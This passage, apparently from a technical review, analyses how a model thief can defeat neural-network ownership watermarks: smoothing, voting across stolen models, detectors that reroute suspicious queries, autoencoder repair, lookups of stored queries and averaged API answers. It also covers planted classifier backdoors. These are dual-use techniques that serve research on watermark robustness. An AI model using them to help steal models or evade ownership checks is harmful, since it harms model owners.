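One of their own constructions, an extreme case, uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through many random cosine functions and trains a simple classifier on the results. The company picks the cosines so that adding one secret vector, the key, reverses the sign of all of them. Adding the key therefore flips the decision for any input that isn't very close to the decision boundary, including noisy copies. If the model outputs "approve" for 70% of the noisy copies of a loan application, it outputs "reject"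 for about 70% of the noisy copies of the same application plus the key.

The two votes therefore disagree at every noise level. The immunization theorem still holds, but only because opposite averages get closer as both approach zero. Near zero, the model no longer distinguishes good applications from bad ones.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. In their best settings, the real key changed at least 99.8% of the model's answers, while a random key changed about half, as expected by chance. They did not test smoothing. That test would be worth running, but a majority vote is unlikely to remove the backdoor and leave a useful classifier, because the construction is symmetric.

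### The owner controls the neighbourhood

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, raise a broader objection. Smoothing relies on the model being right about most inputs near the one in question. That is a reasonable assumption when an honest developer trained the model and an attacker merely alters an input. It fails when the attacker trained the model, because the attacker can pick an input and plant the wrong answer on everything around it. All the noisy copies then vote for the wrong answer. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes, because ordinary inputs almost never fall in that neighbourhood. (Their own remedy queries the model far from the input instead of near it.)

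An owner who trains a watermark can do this, most obviously by training on many noisy copies of each trigger, all with the planted label.

This can leave the answers to other pictures almost intact, even though Gaussian noise moves a CIFAR-10 picture about 55σ in total, because almost all of that movement is in directions unrelated to any particular other picture. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the nearest ordinary picture is 5 away from the trigger. Along the line joining them, the two clouds of noisy copies have centres ten standard deviations apart, so a boundary halfway between them puts only about three copies in ten million on the wrong side. A network with enough capacity could therefore give the planted label to nearly all noisy copies of the trigger and the correct label to nearly all noisy copies of its neighbour.

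The objection proves that an owner can defeat smoothing, but not that existing watermarks do. Adi's scheme does not train the model on noisy versions of its triggers. An owner using DAWN cannot add fifty noisy versions of a trigger to the surrogate's training set, because the thief chooses the pictures and trains the surrogate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that poisoning the training data can also be enough to defeat smoothing, but that requires some control over which examples go into it. The objection is therefore stronger for a resold copy of the owner's model than for a surrogate.

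### Smoothing as a defence against backdoors

In 2020, two groups tried to extend smoothing's guarantees to backdoors. Both concluded that adding noise to the incoming query was not enough, and they also added noise to the training data.

Wang, Cao and colleagues treated training and prediction as one function whose input is the training set plus the query. They randomly changed about a tenth of the pixels and labels, trained a small network, and repeated this to get 10,000 networks that vote on each query. The task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens after training on 100 black-and-white digits. For 36% of test images, they could guarantee a correct answer against an attacker who changes any two values.

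Two changes are very few when the training set and the query together contain more than 79,000 pixels and labels. Even the simplest backdoor of the usual kind needs three: one pixel in one training image, that image's label, and the same pixel in the query. Wang, Cao and colleagues themselves say that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors.

In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) used Gaussian noise and larger models. They trained 1,000 networks on differently noised versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data, and 200 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each network also added its own fixed noise to every query before voting. The triggers were very faint, with a total size of 0.1. The table gives the results for a trigger that changes one pixel. The last two columns cover only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model.

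| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, one model | Ordinary accuracy, vote | Triggered images the vote got right | Of these, with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

The last column gives percentages of all the triggered images in the test. Ordinary accuracy fell by about three points at most, but the vote gave the correct answer for fewer than half of the triggered images. The vote would serve a thief better than that figure suggests, because the thief only needs to keep the judge from getting the watermark response, and any other wrong answer does that too.

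The larger obstacle for the thief is access to training. Someone who resells a stolen model has a finished network and cannot add noise to the data the owner trained it on. A thief who trains a surrogate could add noise during training, but training 1,000 surrogates takes a lot of computation just to evade a watermark.

The guarantee would also fail to cover DAWN's marks. Weber and colleagues limit the size of the pattern an attacker adds to the training images and compare the result with training on the same images without the pattern. DAWN changes only labels, so the two training sets are identical and the guarantee holds trivially. Wang, Cao and colleagues count changed labels, but their guarantee covers at most two, and a DAWN surrogate's training set contains dozens of false labels.

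Two experiments from 2026 smoothed only the inputs, as a thief would, and got opposite results. In *BadImplant*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) planted backdoors in graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected points such as molecules or online discussions. Each trigger was a small cluster of points attached to the graph. As a defence, they added Gaussian noise to the numbers that describe each point and took a majority vote over 100 noisy copies.

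The triggers survived the noise better than the ordinary answers. On a graph version of MNIST, they still worked more than 90% of the time when the noise had cut ordinary accuracy from 90% to 60%. On a graph version of CIFAR-10, they worked about 80% of the time when ordinary accuracy had halved. On two sets of Reddit discussions, they worked about 99% of the time at every noise level, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. In those two datasets, the pattern of connections determines the class, and the noise does not change the connections. The experiment is therefore a weak test of noise in general, but it clearly shows that a vote preserves a trigger that the noise does not alter.

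Yang and colleagues attacked systems that compress an image, send it over a noisy channel and reconstruct it. Their trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which makes the system output a different image chosen by the attacker. Without a defence, the attack worked more than 99.9% of the time under good channel conditions. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to the input and averaging the outputs reduced its success rate to less than 1%. The defence lowered the accuracy of a digit classifier that read the reconstructed images by only 0.17 percentage points on average. They attribute the defence's success to the trigger being so weak that the noise masks it.

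The difference between the two results fits the rule for voting. Gaussian noise obscures a faint pattern because it alters the same pixel values that make up the pattern. Almost no noisy copy then produces the planted answer, so voting cannot restore it. An extra cluster of points stays intact in every copy, so the planted answer wins every vote. Both experiments used hostile backdoors rather than ownership marks, but Adi's scheme relies on the same mechanism. By this comparison, the masks that some owners add to their triggers should be the easiest to remove by smoothing. A stamped square or a line of text should be much harder to remove because it stays legible in most noisy copies.

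### Voting across different stolen models

Except for those that required training many networks, the votes described so far combine one model's answers to many copies of an input. A thief can also combine answers from many models to a single input. Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, suppose that the thief has stolen models for the same task from several owners. The thief's server sends each query, without added noise, to all the stolen models and returns the most common answer, breaking ties at random.

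Seven MNIST networks were each trained on ten abstract triggers of their own with random labels, following Adi's scheme. Every network had more than 99% accuracy and gave the watermark response to all ten of its own triggers. When the seven voted together, each owner recovered at most about 25.5% of the watermark on average. With three networks, the figure was 34%.

This works because all seven models learned what a 4 looks like, but only one learned to label a certain abstract picture as a 4. The other six can only guess at that picture's label. Voting over noisy copies of a query doesn't give the thief this advantage, because a single model answers every copy, and that model has memorised the trigger.

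Some watermark responses survive the vote because the other models happen to guess the same digit or split their votes. If each of the other models picked one of the ten digits at random, the watermark response would win about 32% of the time with seven models and 43% with three. The measured rates are lower, possibly because networks trained on the same digits tend to make the same wrong guess about an unfamiliar picture. But with only ten triggers per network, the gap could also be chance.

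The conclusion that the thief escapes depends even more on the small number of triggers. At a 25.5% match rate, an owner with ten triggers gets two or three matches. This is poor evidence, because an unrelated ten-class model gets three or more about 7% of the time. With the 100 triggers that Adi and colleagues used, the same rate would give the owner about 25 matches, and an unrelated model would reach that number only about once in 75,000 trials.

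More classes make it harder for the thief to evade detection, because an unrelated model is less likely to match a trigger by chance. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that probability is only 0.1% per trigger. Hitaj and Mancini put the share of triggers recovered with seven models at around 15%, roughly the one-in-seven chance of winning a tie in which every model gives a different answer. Combining models therefore lowers the hit rate a great deal, but not to chance. Two matches out of ten would happen by chance about once in 22,000 trials, and 15 out of 100 would be overwhelming evidence of theft.

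The attack also depends on the models having different owners. Three copies of one owner's model share all their triggers and would vote together for the watermark response. Two surrogates trained on the same API's answers to the same pictures would do the same, because DAWN gives a trigger picture the same false label every time it is submitted. The thief also has to steal several good models and run all of them for every query, although this vote should not reduce ordinary accuracy, unlike a vote over noisy copies of the query.

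### Smoothing over a model's weights

Owners also use randomized smoothing, but they add the noise to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They do this to protect a watermark against a thief who tries to remove it by training the model further.

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of the suspect model, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights of each, and measure each copy's hit rate on the clean triggers. The test score is the median hit rate. If the thief has moved the weights by a total distance of less than ε, the score cannot fall below the Φ(−ε/σ) quantile of the hit rates that the owner measured on the original model.

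For example, if ε equals σ, the lower bound on the median hit rate is the 16th percentile. If 84% of the noisy copies of the original model have a hit rate of at least 80%, no change to the weights smaller than σ can push the median below 80%. To make this possible, Bansal and colleagues train the watermark under increasing amounts of weight noise, so that the triggers keep working when the weights change.

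This guarantee does not protect the owner against noise in the queries. A thief who adds noise to the inputs leaves the weights unchanged, so ε is zero and the guarantee holds, but the judge still receives the wrong answers. The certified test also requires the weights, which a suspect who offers only an API does not hand over. The owner can still send the triggers through the API, but without the certificate.

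*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to text-to-image models. It was designed to address a weakness in these models' existing watermarks. For one such watermark, random changes to the weights had to reach a size of 0.009 before verification suffered noticeably, but changes in the most damaging direction had to reach only 0.0003, a thirtieth as much. *Cert-LAS* gives each layer its own noise level, with more noise in the layers most sensitive to further training. It then tests whether the suspect model responds to the watermark more strongly under noise than an unmarked reference model does.

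Their procedure assumes that a verification authority obtains a copy of the suspect model. Evasion at serving time is then useless, because the authority can run the triggers directly on the model, without the noise and voting that the thief's server adds.

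## Can the thief save accuracy by disturbing only suspicious queries?

Noise and majority voting affect every customer, through wrong answers or longer waits. A thief who can recognise verification queries can treat those differently and answer all other queries normally. Lederer and colleagues classify such attacks as watermark invalidation because they block the check without removing the watermark from the model.

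The thief's server runs a detector on each query and sends the ordinary-looking ones straight to the stolen model. For a suspicious picture, it can clean up the image before classifying it, return a random label, or refuse to answer. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* that refusing is risky, because a service can plausibly reject one odd query, but rejecting every trigger looks suspicious. They expect a thief to pass suspicious queries to a cheap substitute model instead, which gives normal-looking answers and carries no watermark.

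### What a false alarm costs

Customers are affected only when the detector mistakes their queries for triggers:

accuracy lost = false-alarm rate × accuracy lost per altered query.

Suppose the stolen model is right 94% of the time and the detector flags 5% of ordinary queries. If a substitute model with 80% accuracy answers those, customers lose 0.05 × 14, or 0.7 percentage points. If the server returns one of ten labels at random, they lose 0.05 × 84, or 4.2 points. Using the substitute for every query would cost the full 14 points. (The calculation assumes that flagged queries are as easy as the rest. Detectors tend to flag odd pictures, which the model may get wrong anyway, so the real loss may be smaller.)

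Almost all alarms will be false. If a judge sends 100 triggers among a million customer queries, a thief with a 5% false-alarm rate will alter about 50,000 answers to customers and at most 100 to the judge.

The detector's skill at catching triggers matters for the hit rate. If it catches a share D of them, a caught trigger still draws the watermark response with probability h, and every missed trigger works, then

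hit rate = (1 − D) + D × h.

Even if the disturbance always works, the hit rate cannot fall below the share of triggers that the detector misses. A detector that misses 10% may be good enough for a model with ten classes, but not for one with 1,000.

### A detector built from the stolen model

Hitaj and Mancini built such a detector by reusing the stolen network. They removed its output layer, so that it returned a list of visual features instead of a label, and trained a small three-layer classifier on those features. The training set contained equal numbers of ordinary photographs and abstract images, some generated by a script and some collected online. Training took 50 passes through the data, each under two seconds on a laptop. The server returns a random label for any query the detector flags.

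The detector classified 93% to 96% of test images correctly when tested with each of five ImageNet networks as the stolen model. Hitaj and Mancini infer that fewer than 10% of triggers would get past the detector, too few to make the owner suspect theft.

The detector's accuracy figure counts both missed triggers and false alarms. If a 93% accurate detector makes both errors equally often, it flags 7% of ordinary queries. Answering those with random labels would lower a 1,000-class model's accuracy from 75% to about 70%. The detector would also miss about seven triggers in 100. An unrelated model would match that many trigger labels by chance less than once in ten billion trials, so the watermark check would still catch the thief.

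Random labels have another weakness. If the server draws a new label each time, a judge who repeats a query will see the answer change. The thief can avoid this by deriving the label from a hash of the picture.

### Repairing suspicious pictures

Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, reduced the cost of each false alarm by repairing the picture. Their attack, query modification, uses an autoencoder that the thief trains on a small sample of ordinary data, such as 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Passing every query through it would lower ordinary accuracy significantly, so the server first applies two tests:

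1. It measures the reconstruction loss, ‖x − AE(x)‖², which is the squared distance between the query x and the autoencoder's version of it. A logo or noise that the autoencoder fails to reproduce makes this large.
2. It compares the model's class probabilities for x and AE(x), using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a stamp turns a ship into an "airplane" and the autoencoder removes the stamp, the probabilities change sharply.

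The server flags a query if either measure exceeds the level that 95% of ordinary pictures stay below. Each test therefore wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary pictures, and the two together wrongly flag between 5% and 10%. For a flagged query, the server returns the model's answer to the reconstructed picture.

Namba and Sakuma measured the detection rate and the effect of the autoencoder separately. The "overall" columns below combine the two results with the formula above, assuming that detection does not depend on whether the repair would work. Every trigger had a hit rate of 100% before the attack.

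| Trigger | CIFAR-10: detected | Hit rate if repaired | Overall | Traffic signs: detected | Hit rate if repaired | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey "TEST" stamp | 98% | 7% | 9% | 14% | 39% | 91% |
| Grey heart | 99% | 2% | 3% | 21% | 8% | 81% |
| Picture with added noise | 100% | 1% | 1% | 51% | 5% | 52% |
| Image of pure noise | 100% | 23% | 23% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Frontier stitching | 100% | 73% | 73% | 3% | 90% | nearly 100% |
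| Handwritten digit | 27% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78% | 97% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack nearly eliminates the stamped and noisy triggers. On traffic signs it mostly fails because of the detector. The tests flag only 21% of the grey hearts, although the autoencoder breaks 92% of those it receives. The thief could lower the alarm thresholds, but that would cause more false alarms.

The handwritten digits are an exception, because the second test catches none of them. The owner trained the CIFAR-10 model to classify every handwritten "1" as an airplane. The autoencoder evidently preserves enough of the digit for the model to recognise it, so the answer never changes. A detector like Hitaj and Mancini's, trained to separate digits from photographs, would probably find them easily. The thief could also attack this watermark in the model itself. Namba and Sakuma cut the digits' hit rate to 1% by pruning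 the model (deleting its smallest weights) and briefly retraining it.

### Triggers that resemble ordinary inputs

An owner can respond by choosing triggers that the autoencoder leaves intact, as Li and Wang propose in *Persistent Watermark for Image Classification Neural Networks by Penetrating the Autoencoder*. Namba and Sakuma's own defense uses ordinary training images and changes only their labels, so there is no stamp to detect or erase.

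Some models lose these memorised labels when a thief prunes the model. Namba and Sakuma therefore added exponential weighting, a training method in which only weights with large absolute values contribute to the model's answers. Pruning removes small weights, so it should no longer be able to erase the triggers without harming the ordinary task. Exponential weighting does not hide the triggers, which rely on looking like ordinary inputs to avoid detection.

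Namba and Sakuma report that the combination resisted both attacks without lowering ordinary accuracy. In *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021), Aramoon, Chen and Qu later pruned and retrained models carrying several watermarks, including this one. Only their own watermark stayed verifiable on all three tasks they tried.

Li and Zhang (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, wanted triggers that look ordinary but contain the owner's logo. They trained an encoder, a network that takes a picture and the logo and produces a nearly identical picture. They also trained a second network to distinguish the altered pictures from untouched ones, which pushed the encoder to hide its changes better. At the same time, they trained the protected model to give each altered picture a randomly chosen label. Marked models gave that label more than 90% of the time, and unmarked ones 9% to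 13% of the time.

They then tested detectors that a thief could build with a tenth of the training data and an equal number of example triggers. They measured each detector's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A simple three-layer detector scored above 0.94 on four older types of watermark but only about 0.5 on the blended triggers. A stronger detector, built on a ResNet-18 network, scored 0.98 on the older types and 0.65 on the blended triggers.

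Converting an AUC into a false-alarm rate requires an assumption about how the detector's scores are distributed. If the scores for triggers and ordinary pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 catches about 90% of triggers at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector with an AUC of 0.65 catches about 14% at the same rate, which leaves a hit rate of around 86% even if the server successfully alters every flagged query.

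This makes the blended triggers hard to single out, but not resistant to noise. Li and Zhang tested robustness by training the marked models further, which gives little evidence of how the watermark holds up when queries are disturbed. They acknowledge that smaller changes hide better but mark the model less effectively. Faint patterns are also the easiest for random noise to cover.

### Labels that are too stable

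A pattern strong enough to survive noise can give the thief a different clue, because the model's answers to it may be unusually stable. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes two backdoor detectors that look for this stability. STRIP disturbs an input several times and measures the entropy of the predicted classes, which is zero when they all agree and grows as they spread out. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the answer stays the same. Both rely on the tendency of backdoor inputs to keep their labels under disturbances that change the labels of ordinary inputs.

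For example, suppose the server makes ten heavily disturbed copies of a truck photograph, and the model calls four of them "truck", three "car", two "ship" and one "bird". The entropy is

H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits.

If the same photograph has a white square and the model labels all ten copies "airplane", the entropy is zero. The server flags queries with very low entropy.

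The noise has to be strong, because under mild noise a clear photograph of a truck also gets the same label every time. Strong noise does not directly reduce accuracy, since the server uses the noisy copies only for detection and answers unflagged queries from the clean picture. But the server has to run the model on all the copies of every query, so this method does not save computation.

The graph triggers of Khan and colleagues would be easy targets. They withstood noise better than the ordinary answers did, which helps them survive a majority vote but also lets the thief recognise them.

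This makes it hard for the owner to choose a trigger. Noise can erase a trigger that works only within a small neighbourhood, while one with a strong pattern survives the noise, but its stability makes it noticeable.

A trigger can escape this dilemma if its label is about as stable under noise as that of a typical photograph. A consistency check can flag only triggers that are more stable than ordinary inputs, and noise strong enough to break a trigger of ordinary stability also breaks ordinary answers. An owner who trains the model can try to reach this level of stability by adding disturbed copies of the triggers to the training data and adjusting how strongly they are disturbed. The triggers would also have to look ordinary, since a detector that examines only the picture could flag them however stable they are.

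Some evidence suggests that backdoors without a pattern are harder to detect, but it concerns a different task. Berta and colleagues trained models to classify natural pictures from an unrelated category as one of the normal classes. They adapted SCALE-UP to decide whether a whole model contained such a backdoor and scored it with Youden's J, the share of backdoored models caught minus the share of clean models wrongly flagged. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. SCALE-UP scored between 0.07 and 0.50 on models trained on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

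SCALE-UP normally checks one input at a time, but in this test it never received the pictures that set off the backdoor, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether it would flag a trigger sent by a judge. Berta and colleagues' own detector reached a perfect score in several settings, but it compares the suspect model with 14 clean and 14 backdoored models trained on the same data. A thief would need that data and the training recipe to make those models, and a thief who had both would have little reason to steal one.

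### DAWN's wrongly labelled photographs

DAWN's triggers differ from the thief's other training pictures only in their false labels, so a detector that examines only the pictures cannot identify them.

Szyller and colleagues also tested a filter that uses the model's internal activity. It records the last hidden layer's activity for each training picture, reduces it to three numbers, and sorts the pictures into two clusters. The smaller cluster is supposed to contain the triggers. Across six models with 250 triggers each, the smaller clusters held an average of 67 triggers (26.8%) and 26.4% of the clean pictures, so discarding pictures at random would have worked about as well. A thief who used this filter to decide which queries to disturb would alter about a quarter of customers' queries and miss almost three-quarters of the judge's.

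A thief may be able to distinguish such triggers from normal queries, although Namba and Sakuma argue that this is impossible because the thief sees only pictures without labels. The thief also has the model, and Namba and Sakuma's own second test uses the model's predictions. For example, a surrogate might have memorised one truck photograph as "frog". The autoencoder changes the picture slightly, and if the memorised region is small, the model will label the changed picture "truck". The test would flag the query because the label changed, even though the original picture looks normal.

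Searching for excessive stability therefore misses DAWN's triggers, but the thief may be able to find them by looking for unusually unstable answers. The thief could compare the model's answer on the clean picture with a majority vote over noisy copies, and return the vote only when the two disagree strongly. DAWN's CIFAR-10 ResNet kept most of its hits under mild noise, so mild noise would expose few triggers. Stronger noise would expose more but would also flag many ordinary pictures. How much accuracy the thief would lose is unknown without accuracy figures for the same noise levels.

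Aramoon and colleagues avoid false labels by encoding their watermark, a string of bits, in how small changes to certain pixel values affect the model's error on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. To read it through an API that returns class probabilities, the owner changes one value at a time by 0.0001 and compares the results. They argue that query modification cannot work here because the pictures are normal training data. They also report that the watermark stayed readable under random noise that did not badly damage ordinary accuracy.

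The sequence of queries is more unusual than the individual pictures. Reading a 64-bit mark from the CIFAR-10 model takes 385 nearly identical versions of each of 50 pictures, or 19,250 queries. A server that compares incoming queries with recent ones could easily notice the repetition.

### Looking up the thief's own queries

A thief who extracted a model through DAWN can also store every picture they sent to the owner's API and watch for exact copies, because all the triggers are among those pictures. Customers will rarely send the same files.

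In measurements by Szyller and colleagues, finding an exact match in a hash table took 28 to 44 milliseconds per query. If the judge adds slight noise to each trigger, the thief has to find the stored picture nearest to the query instead. Using straight-line distance, this took 0.6 seconds for 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 7.4 seconds for 100,000 ImageNet pictures. Their slowest classifier took 9 milliseconds per prediction, so the thief could have run it about 800 times during the ImageNet search.

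Szyller and colleagues concluded that the search was too slow for a commercial service. Their paper first appeared in 2019, and its timings come from a search that compares the query with every stored picture. The timings also seem to depend heavily on the software, since searching the ImageNet collection took only 12 times as long as searching the CIFAR-10 collection, even though it holds 98 times as many pixel values.

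Search time is probably no longer an obstacle. At one byte per value, the 100,000 ImageNet pictures take up about 15 gigabytes. A current data-centre chip that reads 3 terabytes per second can read them all in about 5 milliseconds, without an index. Approximate nearest-neighbour indexes, which are standard in image search, reduce each picture to a short list of numbers and compare the query with only a small part of the collection. This typically takes milliseconds for millions of entries. For very slight noise, the thief may not need a distance search. Shrinking each picture and rounding its brightness values would give most near-identical copies the same code, and a hash table could then find them.

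The judge can add more noise, but the noise itself may make the queries look suspicious. Namba and Sakuma's tests flagged every noise-covered trigger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only about half on MNIST and traffic signs.

Szyller and colleagues' other objection still applies. A query close to a stored picture need not be a copy of it, so the thief has to choose a maximum distance, and customers whose pictures fall within it get altered answers. They did not measure how much accuracy this loses. The loss may be small, because a new photograph is seldom nearly identical to any of 100,000 others, and the thief can send close matches to a substitute model. Only a thief who built a surrogate can use this attack. Someone who resells a copy of a model marked with Adi's abstract pictures has never seen the triggers, so they have no stored pictures to compare queries with.

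## Can a thief average the watermark out of an API's answers?

A thief who copies a model through the owner's API can submit several slightly different versions of each picture, compare the answers, and keep false answers out of the surrogate's training data.

### Discarding, voting and averaging

Any change to a picture gives it a new hash, so DAWN will almost always return the model's real answer for a near-copy of a marked picture. Szyller and colleagues recognised that a thief who gets different answers for a picture and its near-copy can drop both from the training set. The thief can also keep the picture and use the majority answer.

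The table compares these methods for 100,000 pictures. It assumes that the model itself would give every version of a picture the same answer.

| Method | Queries | Pictures lost | False labels left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query per picture | 100,000 | none | 500 |
| Two versions, drop the picture if they disagree | 200,000 | about 1,000 | 2 or 3 |
| Two versions, and a third if they disagree | about 201,000 | almost none | 7 or 8 |
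| Three versions, majority answer | 300,000 | almost none | 7 or 8 |
| Ten versions, majority answer | 1,000,000 | none | none |

The last column gives upper limits because a false label survives only if two marked versions get the same wrong answer, and DAWN picks each version's wrong answer separately.

The thief needs far fewer than ten versions against a plain hash. Sending two versions, and a third only if the answers disagree, removes nearly all the false labels and takes about twice the usual number of queries.

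Losing 1% of the pictures hardly matters, but discarding every picture whose near-copies get different answers can also remove pictures close to a decision boundary. Those pictures are the most useful for working out where the boundary runs. The thief can keep them by taking the majority answer instead.

If the API returns probabilities, the thief can average them instead of counting votes, but averaging leaves a trace of the false answer that a majority vote would remove. Suppose the model gives a picture 90% "truck" and 2% "frog", and DAWN swaps the two probabilities for one version out of three. The average is then 61% "truck" and 31% "frog". The right label still comes first, but a surrogate trained on this average learns to give "frog" too high a probability.

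The changes can be too small to see, so the thief should lose almost no accuracy by using the extra versions. Szyller and colleagues used the plain hash in their main experiments, without the coarser code they had proposed.

### What the extra queries cost

At a hypothetical price of one dollar per thousand queries, labelling 100,000 pictures costs $100 if the thief sends one version of each, $300 with three versions and $1,000 with ten. Training costs less. Lukas and colleagues put it at about $43 of rented computing time for an ImageNet model trained from scratch.

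A fixed limit on the number of queries could hurt the thief more than the price. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, tested this for a different defence, in which the owner adds Gaussian noise to the model's internal representation of each input. A thief can reduce that noise by repeating the same query and averaging the answers. But under a fixed limit, every repetition leaves fewer queries for new inputs:

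| Repetitions of each query | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% |
| 2 | 51.3% |
| 4 | 28.3% |
| 10 | 17.2% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that averaging is economically impractical. That conclusion depends on their small query limit, apparently a tenth of the training set. On a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this limit would allow 5,000 queries, so a thief who sent each picture ten times would have only 500 different pictures to learn from.

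A thief with a larger query allowance can more easily submit several versions of each picture. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues found that a thief needed about 20,000 pictures to train a good surrogate from scratch, but only about 5,000 when starting from a network already trained on other photographs. Submitting three versions of each of those 5,000 pictures would take 15,000 queries, fewer than the 50,000 that many extraction experiments allow. On ImageNet, the thief needed at least 500,000 pictures, so three versions of each would take 1.5 million queries and ten would take 5 million.

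### The Smoothing Attack

Lukas and colleagues designed their smooth retraining attack specifically against DAWN, and later papers call it the Smoothing Attack. The thief sends three randomly cropped or mirrored versions of each picture and trains on the average of the three answers.

Lukas and colleagues set DAWN to mark 1% or 2% of answers, more than Szyller and colleagues had proposed. Even at 2%, only about one picture in 850 gets false answers for two or more of its three versions.

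On CIFAR-10, smooth retraining was the only attack that removed DAWN's watermark. The watermark survived when the thief trained a surrogate on single answers, whether the thief used the same network design, a different one or a pretrained network. On ImageNet, all three simpler attacks also removed it, so the thief didn't need to average answers.

Changing one pixel is enough to change a picture's plain hash, so cropping alters the picture much more than is needed to evade a hash check. Cropping may still be useful, because Lukas and colleagues describe DAWN as recognising similar pictures and giving them the same label. A crop is more likely than a one-pixel change to escape such a check.

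The attack also works against some defences that alter an API's answers to spoil the surrogate rather than to mark it. *QUEEN* (2024) reports one test in which a smoothing thief's surrogate reached 65.4% accuracy against an unprotected model and between 53% and 65% against seven earlier defences. QUEEN's own defence reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 10%. These figures do not show whether the surrogate carries a watermark.

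### Four watermarks under averaging

Xu and colleagues tried the Smoothing Attack on four existing watermarks and on their own, Neural Honeytrace, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Besides DAWN, the existing schemes were:

- **EWE** (entangled watermark embeddings). The owner stamps a small pattern on pictures from one class and trains the model to assign them to another. An extra term in the training pushes the model to represent stamped pictures and ordinary ones in similar ways, so that a surrogate that learns the ordinary task also picks up the trigger.
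- **The composite backdoor.** The trigger combines ordinary features from existing classes instead of adding a foreign pattern.
- **MEA-Defender.** This scheme also uses composite triggers. It trains the model to keep its output for a trigger close to its outputs for the two ingredients, which should help the watermark pass to a surrogate.

In the January 2026 version of the experiments, the thief used KnockoffNet, an extraction method that sends randomly chosen pictures from an unrelated collection. The thief chose 50,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet to copy a CIFAR-10 model, and 50,000 from ImageNet to copy a model that recognises 200 kinds of birds (CUB-200). The Smoothing Attack sent three randomly altered versions of each picture, or 150,000 queries for each model. The table gives the hit rates on the finished surrogates.

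| Watermark | CIFAR-10, single answers | CIFAR-10, averaged | CUB-200, single answers | CUB-200, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | 49.1% | 6.5% | 45.5% | 0.2% |
| EWE | 39.9% | 2.1% | 50.4% | 1.6% |
| Composite backdoor | 43.8% | 10.8% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| MEA-Defender | 61.8% | 15.6% | 69.4% | 4.0% |
| Neural Honeytrace | 65.0% | 68.8% | 52.8% | 34.2% |

On CIFAR-10, averaging removed at least three-quarters of the hits for each of the four older schemes and lowered the surrogates' accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. On the bird pictures it removed over 90% of the hits, but accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points, from around 74% to 68%. A random crop may cut off the small details that often distinguish one kind of bird from another.

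DAWN's hash explains its fall. The other three are harder to explain, because the owner trains those marks into the model instead of having the API falsify random answers. A surrogate presumably learns the trigger from small shifts in the scores of pictures that share some of the trigger's features. Cropping and mirroring may disturb that resemblance, and averaging would then dilute the shifts.

Training on varied pictures can also make a surrogate less likely to learn unusual patterns, even without averaging. Training one control surrogate on a single random crop of each picture and another on 150,000 different pictures would separate the effect of averaging from the effects of cropping and of sending more queries.

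### Can the owner make up for it with more queries?

With the error risks used earlier, Xu and colleagues' formula gives the number of queries a test needs as N = 77.3/d², where d is the hit rate. For DAWN on CIFAR-10, N rises from about 320 to about 18,600 as the hit rate falls from 49.1% to 6.45% (unrounded). These counts come from the printed formula; the figures in their table are half as large.

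The same calculation gives about 3,200 queries for MEA-Defender after averaging, 6,600 for the composite backdoor and 175,000 for EWE. The owner can produce new triggers for these schemes as needed, so a judge willing to send thousands of queries could probably still identify a copy marked with MEA-Defender. The formula overstates the absolute numbers, so the judge would need fewer queries in practice.

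A model owner who uses DAWN has only the triggers that come from the thief's own queries. With 109 triggers, a hit rate 6.5 percentage points above chance is too weak to prove theft, because an unrelated ten-class model would do as well about 2% of the time.

But the thief's extra queries also give the owner more triggers. If DAWN marks 0.5% of 150,000 queries, the owner has 750 triggers. At the same hit rate, the judge would count about 123 matches, compared with 75 expected by chance. An unrelated model would match that many less than once in a million trials. The Smoothing Attack might therefore fail on CIFAR-10 against an owner who keeps marking at that rate. On the bird pictures, the same 750 triggers would produce only about two more matches than expected by chance, so the thief would escape detection.

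The thief can weaken this advantage by sending each version from a different account. DAWN keeps a separate list of triggers for each client, so the owner would have three lists of about 250 triggers each and need to work out that they belong together.

### How Neural Honeytrace answers averaging

Neural Honeytrace alters many answers slightly, according to how closely each query resembles a trigger. It leaves the owner's model unchanged and works on the answers as follows:

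1. The server reads the model's internal features for the query and measures their similarity, s, to the features of a trigger.
2. It mixes the watermark response into the ordinary scores, with a larger share for more similar queries.
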